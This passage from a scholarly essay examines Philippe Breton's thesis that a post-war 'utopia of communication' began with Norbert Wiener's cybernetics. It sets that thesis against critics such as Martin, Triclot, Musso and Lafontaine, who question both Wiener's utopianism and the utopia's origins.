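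Pontoizeau (2016), in *La pluralité des rapports à la technique et la science politique plurielle*, reads Wiener less favourably. He argues that Wiener falls back on something close to scientific neutrality, in which scientists develop the machines and politicians answer for their use. Wiener's statement that the danger lies in "what man makes of" the machine seems to fit this reading. But Wiener's chapter on secrecy also criticises scientists. He calls many of those who run military science sorcerers' apprentices, and warns that a conscience bought once will be bought twice. He also refused to do military work after the war. Pontoizeau is more convincing when he says that Wiener never explains why people put so much faith in calculation.

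The exchange counts heavily against reading Wiener as an advocate of government by machine. Dubarle invented the governing machine largely as a warning, and Wiener endorsed the warning and extended it to human officials. But the exchange also shows that distrust of politicians was respectable enough in 1948 for a friar to voice it in a national newspaper, and others later concluded, as Wiener had refused to, that machines should govern. Pontoizeau mentions the sculptor Nicolas Schöffer, whose book *La ville cybernétique* (1972) imagined a city governed by computers. In *Le Prince et l'automate*, Wunenburger (2025) finds a similar hope in today's "smart cities", whose planners want to replace human managers with programmed machines because they consider human knowledge and decisions always approximate.

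These examples also show a conflict within the utopia. Breton says that networks were supposed to replace the state, but Dubarle's machine would make the state unbeatable. One person could hardly want both, so Breton may have combined the hopes of different people into one doctrine.

### How openness is supposed to produce intolerance

According to Badir, Breton argues that people's neglect of the content of messages leads to a relativism in which everything is open to argument, and that this relativism drives disoriented people towards ideologies of exclusion.

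The first step is plausible, and Wiener had made a similar complaint. He says that when people communicate without needing to, only for the prestige of joining a kind of priesthood, their messages become much worse and convey far less. He was thinking of perfunctory doctoral theses and of novels by young men who merely wanted to be novelists. His theory may have encouraged this fault, since his measure of information ignores meaning. But someone can use that measure and still think some messages are better than others, as Wiener plainly did.

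It is less clear why argument should lead to relativism. People who argue usually suppose that some reasons are better than others. In his article on Asimov, Breton complains that networks favour information at the expense of argument, and that exchanges on the Internet are quick, reactive and uncommitted. Perhaps he means that everything is now open to comment while very little is argued through. That would reconcile the two statements, but relativism would then come from too little argument.

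The dates are a problem for the last step of Breton's argument. Fascist movements offered simple values and a stable picture of society in the 1920s and 1930s, but by Breton's account communication became a value only after 1945, so the utopia can't be necessary for such movements. At most it revived or strengthened them, and to show that, Breton would have to compare people who had absorbed the utopia with people who had not.

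In Badir's summary, the new solitude outside the networks has to do with oversized cities and the decline of marriage. Badir calls this isolation more pernicious than the older kind, and perhaps harder to bear. At Namur, however, Breton worried about people inside the networks, who communicate constantly but rarely meet. Both groups may well be lonely, but in that case the networks explain rather little of their loneliness.

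Badir similarly objects that Breton explains both the loss of conviction and its opposite, the appeal of simple convictions. A possible reply is that the man without interior is only the utopia's ideal person, which real people never became. On this reading, they still want convictions, and they adopt simple ones because a culture devoted to communicating offers them nothing better.

That removes the contradiction but weakens the book's larger claim. If real people kept their inner lives, what emerged after 1945 was a new way of talking about people, and Breton can no longer present the man without interior as a description of modern life. Yet the utopia must have changed real people somewhat, or nobody would have lost their bearings. At most, he can claim that the ideal weakened people's convictions without destroying their need for them. This is believable, but it needs evidence about actual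 people, and Badir says the book picks out a few facts here and there that favour its thesis.

Badir also complains that Breton hardly engages with other philosophers. Breton mentions Gianni Vattimo and Michel Foucault only in passing, and Badir wanted him to compare *homo communicans* with Jean-François Lyotard's postmodern man and Luc Ferry's *homo aestheticus*. Lyotard would have been a useful opponent because he had argued in 1979 that people no longer believed the grand stories of progress and emancipation that once justified their knowledge and politics. If he was right, people could have lost their bearings even without a utopia of communication.

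## Whether Wiener was a utopian, and whether the utopia began with him

Breton calls Wiener's society of communication a utopia. Agathe Martin (2014), in *Norbert Wiener*, looked for one in Wiener's own writings and found very little. She read *Cybernetics*, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, two letters from the archives and *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book about machines and religion.

### A pessimist with an ideal

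Martin uses "utopia" to mean a picture of an ideal future society. In her reading, Wiener instead offers the Americans of his time a choice. Computers could serve private profit and the military, or they could help build a society without hierarchy, where information circulates freely and nobody treats it as merchandise. Wiener prefers the second, but he writes little about it and thinks the first far more likely.

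Most of the statements by Wiener that Martin collects are warnings. Wiener expected computers to devalue the work of the brain, as earlier machines had devalued the work of the arm, and he expected an unprecedented economic crisis to follow. He worried about automatic weapons because nobody can undo their effects, so he wanted programs to stop before they did anything irreversible. In 1964 he described the future as an ever harder struggle against the limits of human intelligence, not a comfortable hammock.

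Martin cites two other scholars against Breton. She reports that Ronan Le Roux, who wrote a thesis on French cybernetics, complains that commentators forget or caricature Wiener's social thought. Le Roux finds three main concerns in it: opposition to those who sell information or keep it secret, the importance of memory, and the part science plays in keeping a society stable. The philosopher Terrell Bynum describes Wiener's method as asking how a technology affects human values, identifying the ethical problems it creates, and looking for the uses most likely to improve the world. Martin takes both accounts as evidence of pragmatism. But Bynum also says that Wiener wanted to remake society with the involvement of everyone from workers and governments to philosophers, which is an ambitious goal for a pragmatist.

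Pessimism is a poor test of whether someone is a utopian, since Thomas More, who invented the word "utopia", ended his book by saying that he wished for many features of his imaginary commonwealth but did not expect to see them. Martin's point about the missing plan is stronger, because Wiener had an ideal but hardly a design for a society. More describes the working hours, meals and marriages of his Utopians, whereas Wiener recommends little beyond small communities, plenty of feedback and information that nobody owns.

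### Politics without a science of society

Wiener's political activity also suggests that he did not expect communication to put things right by itself. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* published his letter "A Scientist Rebels", a reply to an engineer at Boeing, which was working on guided missiles. Wiener refused to send the engineer his work and promised to publish nothing that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". The historian of science Mathieu Triclot recounts in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* that Wiener also wrote against the hydrogen bomb and corresponded for several years with Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union, about automated factories. They considered setting up a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists, but never did.

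Triclot points out that Wiener was in a difficult position. He felt responsible for what he had helped to invent, but he knew that inventions no longer depended on one person. If he kept his ideas to himself, others would soon have them anyway, perhaps with less concern for the consequences. He therefore decided to give the computer as much publicity as possible, so that people could prepare for it.

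The last chapter of the original *Cybernetics*, the one about beehives and villages, is even harder to fit into a utopia. Near the end, Wiener says he does not believe in a mathematical science of society. One of his reasons is that social scientists cannot separate themselves from what they observe. A study of the stock market, for example, is likely to upset it.

His other reason is that social scientists have too few comparable cases. If an event happens half the time, an estimate of its frequency from 10,000 observations will typically be wrong by about half a percentage point, while an estimate from 25 will be wrong by about ten points. An engineer can easily take 10,000 readings from a circuit, but a student of financial crises may have 25 cases, and the banks and the laws change between crises. Wiener concludes that much of the subject belongs to the "narrative method of the professional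 historian".

This must have disappointed some of his colleagues. Many of the social scientists in the cybernetics group belonged to the World Federation for Mental Health, a movement that hoped to use the human sciences, particularly psychoanalysis, to resolve political and social tensions. They thought cybernetics could help. In this respect they look more like Breton's utopians than Wiener does.

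Triclot still held this view of Wiener in 2024. In *Ontology and the Politics of Information in the First Cybernetics*, he writes that Wiener thought it impossible to apply engineering to society and considered the attempt a kind of fraud. But Wiener did use cybernetic concepts in political argument, and Triclot gives three examples.

For Wiener, entropy means that disorder must win in the end, so political action can at most create and maintain local enclaves of organisation and knowledge. He calls human beings "shipwrecked passengers on a doomed planet" and asks only that they go down with dignity. Triclot calls this view a tragic humanism.

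Wiener also argues that information makes a bad commodity. A good commodity keeps most of its value as it passes from hand to hand, but information loses value with time and picks up noise in transmission. Triclot notes that today's opponents of intellectual property argue almost the reverse, that people can share information without any loss. Wiener's argument is not very convincing, because fresh fish also loses value quickly and people still trade it. But he does try to draw a political conclusion from his theory of information here, which gives some support to Breton's remark about a science that claims to contain its own ethics.

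Triclot's remaining example is about robots. Wiener thought people were better at reasoning in undefined situations and machines at logical calculation, so an employer could replace a worker with a machine only after reducing the job to something less than human. Triclot admits that machine learning now threatens this argument.

He also mentions Wiener's article "Too Big for Private Enterprise", which defends public authorities' role in looking after long-term interests that a country cannot leave to the first businessman who comes along. The article contradicts Breton's claim that Wiener wanted communication networks to replace the state.

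### Whether a pessimist can found a utopia

Breton could accept all this and reply that a book can found a utopia whatever its author's mood, because readers may keep the hopes and drop the warnings. Sefiane (2015), in *La « société de l'information »*, suggests that something like this happened. She argues that Wiener's idea of an information society originally called for vigilance about human progress, and that the idea came back with the Internet while people forgot this part. She also complains that people take the cybernetic origin of the information society for granted.

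For the reply to work, Breton would have to show that the people who promoted the utopia had read Wiener, or had learned from someone who had, and that they took something from him that they could not easily have found elsewhere. The word "feedback" in a politician's speech would not be enough, because by then it was in common use.

Some evidence does connect Wiener to the builders of computer networks. The psychologist J.C.R. Licklider took part in the cybernetics group's 1950 conference, where he asked the others to clarify what they meant by "digital" and "analogue". Triclot says that Wiener's interest in artificial limbs influenced Licklider's later idea of a "symbiosis" between people and computers. In the 1960s Licklider directed American military funding for computer research, and his office's work led to the first version of the Internet. But Licklider's idea of a partnership between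 a person and a machine falls short of the utopia of a society without secrets.

The sculptor Nicolas Schöffer, who later imagined a city governed by computers, is a clearer case of a utopian who drew on cybernetics. He made "cybernetic" towers of light and staged ballets in which robots danced with people, and in 1957 he wrote to Wiener about them. Wiener answered drily that the projects had no direct connection with cybernetics.

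Other evidence counts against Breton. Martin finds that hackers and free-software developers, whom commentators often describe as Wiener's heirs, hardly ever refer to him. In her view, they act first and work out their utopia afterwards, so they have little need for a founding text. Social scientists also lost interest in him. In *Automaten*, Rudolf Stichweh found no article on Wiener or cybernetics in the 16,695 pages of the *International Encyclopedia of the Social & Behavioral Sciences* (2001), though he did find one on the cyborg.

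An idea can spread after people forget its source, and Triclot speaks of "a cybernetics without cybernetics". He attributes this to the field's failure to become a university discipline, which left its founders unable to control how others used the word. That is plausible, but it makes Breton's thesis harder to test. If citations of Wiener count as evidence of his influence, their absence should count at least a little against it.

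### Railways before computers

Musso (2000), in *Le cyberespace, figure de l'utopie technologique réticulaire*, places the origin of the utopia more than a century before Wiener. His article, which appeared in the same issue of *Sociologie et sociétés* as Breton's on Asimov, starts with Henri de Saint-Simon (1760–1825), a French social theorist who compared society to a body in which money circulates like blood. Physicians had described networks inside the human body since antiquity, but around 1800 engineers began to build them outside it. Saint-Simon used the idea of the network to explain how a society could pass peacefully from a feudal system, which rules by force, to an industrial one simply by letting money circulate freely.

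In 1832 Saint-Simon's disciple Michel Chevalier called the railway the most perfect symbol of "universal association". Four years later he wrote that improving communication meant working for liberty, equality and democracy, because better transport shortens the distance between classes as well as between places. Musso sees an important change from Saint-Simon, who used the network to think about social change, to his disciples, who believed that building the network would bring social change about. In Musso's account, people have revived this belief for electricity, the telephone, the computer and the Internet.

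The comparison between networks and nerves is also older than cybernetics. The sociologist Herbert Spencer, a former railway engineer, compared the telegraph wire beside a railway line to the nerve that runs beside an artery. In 1908 the head of the American telephone company AT&T described its network as the nervous system of the country's economic and social life. Wiener and his colleagues gave the comparison a mathematical form and a much larger audience.

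This is a serious problem for part of Breton's thesis. If the belief that communication produces a good society was already common in the 1830s, Hiroshima and cybernetics can't explain where it came from, and can at most explain why it returned. Al Gore's promise that new networks would promote democracy is also much closer to Chevalier than to anything in Wiener, who thought the owners of the press and radio were making society less stable.

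But Musso's history does not explain all of Breton's utopia. Chevalier wanted railways to bring people together, including the peoples of East and West, while Asimov's Solarians use their network to stay apart. Chevalier also did not define a person as a set of exchanges. Musso finds a contempt for the body in cyberspace literature, above all in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, whose hero regards his own flesh as "meat". He connects this contempt with a very old religious wish to become pure spirit, but he does not find it in the railway builders.

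Musso also has to explain how the belief was passed on. He says that people who repeat the myth of cyberspace draw on Saint-Simonian memories without knowing it, and he relies largely on resemblances between texts. If resemblance is not enough to make Gore a follower of Wiener, the same is true of Chevalier. But Musso has an easier case to make, because he needs to show only that the belief is older than 1942, and the quotations from Chevalier do that.

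Breton had read Musso's earlier book on the subject, and he tries to account for it in the Asimov article. He writes that economic liberalism, and especially the Saint-Simonian ideal of the network, soon overtook Wiener's libertarian project, and that the two have been in conflict ever since. This describes the conflict between hackers and salesmen on the Internet of the 1990s quite well. But an ideal from the 1830s could overtake a theory from the 1940s only if it had survived or somebody had revived it. If it had survived, the West already had a utopia of communication when Wiener began.

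Armand Mattelart, a historian of communication, traces the information society back even further. In *Cibernética y sociedad de la información*, Siles González (2007) compares his account, which links it to a "mystique of number" and a geopolitical project older than the modern notion of information, with that of Breton and Proulx, who treat it as the latest form of a way of thinking drawn mainly from cybernetics. According to Martin, Mattelart gives Wiener some part in the rise of technical thinking but sees nothing utopian in him. The phrase "information society" did not come from Wiener's circle. Simioni (2002), in *Un nouvel esprit pour le capitalisme*, says that it probably appeared in Japan in the early 1960s.

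These histories are largely about different things. Mattelart traces a faith in numbers, Musso a faith in networks, and Breton the idea of a person who consists of messages. Their accounts conflict when Breton dates the whole utopia to the 1940s. His subtitle claims only that the "man without interior" emerged then, which the history of the railways does not contradict.

### From Wiener to French theory

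The sociologist Céline Lafontaine took up this narrower claim in *L'empire cybernétique* (2004). She argues that cybernetics gave much of post-war philosophy and social science a model of the person as a processor of information, and that this model undermined the humanist idea of a free subject who can reflect and act politically. Beaudry (2005), in *L'effacement des frontières de l'intériorité*, presents Lafontaine's book as a continuation of Breton's.

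Lafontaine's evidence is strongest where she shows one thinker learning from another. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson belonged to the original cybernetics group and described the individual in terms of codes and messages. Claude Lévi-Strauss brought cybernetic ideas back to France after meeting the linguist Roman Jakobson in the United States, and Jacques Lacan then took up Lévi-Strauss's approach in psychoanalysis. Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari borrowed the idea of a "plateau" from Bateson. Her case for Michel Foucault is weaker, at least in Beaudry's summary. Lafontaine thinks cybernetics attracted him because he gave so much importance to the power of systems, but he could have got that emphasis from many other places.

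Lafontaine extends the history to the posthuman, the idea that technology will take people beyond their present nature. In a 2005 lecture, which Université Laval reported in *Fin de l'humanisme ou nouvelle Renaissance?*, she discussed the biologist Walter Gilbert's prediction that decoding the genome would soon let scientists put a human being on a CD-ROM. She said that Gilbert was repeating what Wiener had said in the 1950s. The resemblance is only partial, because the person Wiener imagined sending by telegraph kept their memories, whereas a genome contains nothing its owner has learned and so preserves much less of a person's interior.

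In the same lecture, Lafontaine said that the first cyberneticians themselves hoped intelligent machines would help run society, as a way of atoning for the Holocaust and the atomic bomb. Some may have hoped so, but Wiener had endorsed Dubarle's warning.

In *Céline Lafontaine, L'empire cybernétique*, Robillard (2005) admires Lafontaine's analysis of the theories but doubts that it can support her historical conclusion. She compares the content of the theories to try to show that private foundations and American military money determined how cybernetics developed and how widely it spread. Robillard replies that such comparisons can reveal symptoms of a historical process but cannot explain it. He also thinks that she does not clearly separate academic thought from popular culture. He would like sociologists to study how ideas pass from one to the other, and Breton's thesis needs such a study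 too.

Beaudry is more sympathetic, though he expects critics to say that Lafontaine reduces rich and complicated schools of thought to a single source. She answered her critics in 2005 by proposing a humanism based on the difference between living and non-living things rather than between mind and body. Beaudry agrees that this matters but doubts it is enough.

Breton and Lafontaine draw on each other's work, so hers does not independently confirm his. Breton's Asimov article cites an earlier article of hers for the claim that cybernetic ideas reached the Western imagination through the social sciences, and her book continues his. The evidence about Bateson and Lévi-Strauss is useful to both, but it should be counted only once.

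Breton's thesis also affects what later readers know of Wiener. Siles González, writing in Costa Rica, quotes Wiener directly in some places and through Breton in others. One passage he takes from Breton defines communication as a permanent play of information reacting to other information. He also repeats Breton's view that Wiener saw the world as consisting entirely of "mediations". A reader who learns about Wiener this way is likely to find Breton's interpretation obvious.

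### Breton's later versions

Breton himself kept revising the story. In *Le culte de l'Internet* (2000), he treated enthusiasm for the network as a new form of religion. David Bade's English translation, with an introduction by the information scholar Ronald Day, appeared in 2011.

By 2002 Breton thought the enthusiasm was fading. According to Martin's summary of his article of that year, "The information society: from utopia to disenchantment", Breton argues that talk of an information society was especially strong in the 1990s, then declined as the public began to discuss the damage done by unrestrained economic liberalism on the Internet and the growing number of immoral websites.

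The decline did not go very far. In December 2003 governments met for a World Summit on the Information Society, and just before it opened the sociologist Dominique Wolton attacked the idea of an information society in the newspaper *Libération*. In an extract that Café pédagogique (2003) reprinted, he says the information society was once the utopia of people who dreamed of changing the world with computers, as others had dreamed of changing it with radio and television, and then became the ideology of industrialists. This is close to Breton's account of a libertarian project overtaken by liberalism, but Wolton treats the dream as one that returns with each new medium and did not need Wiener to start it.

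Breton (2005) offers a different explanation in *La "société de la connaissance"*. He argues that the phrase "knowledge society" had replaced "communication society" without a change in meaning. He describes two reductions behind the new phrase. People first identify knowledge with science, particularly science tied to technology, and then reduce scientific knowledge to information that machines can handle. Political opinion no longer counts as legitimate knowledge. A citizen's judgement that a law is unjust, for example, has no obvious place in such a society because it is neither a scientific result nor data.

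Breton still traces the content of the idea to the cybernetics of the 1940s, but he now says the confusion of knowledge with science began in the Renaissance, which brings him closer to the long histories of Musso and Mattelart. The change of name also makes his thesis harder to refute. In 2002 he could point to a fading slogan as a sign of disenchantment, and in 2005 he could say the same utopia had survived under another slogan. He would need to say which beliefs people would have to give up for the utopia to be over.
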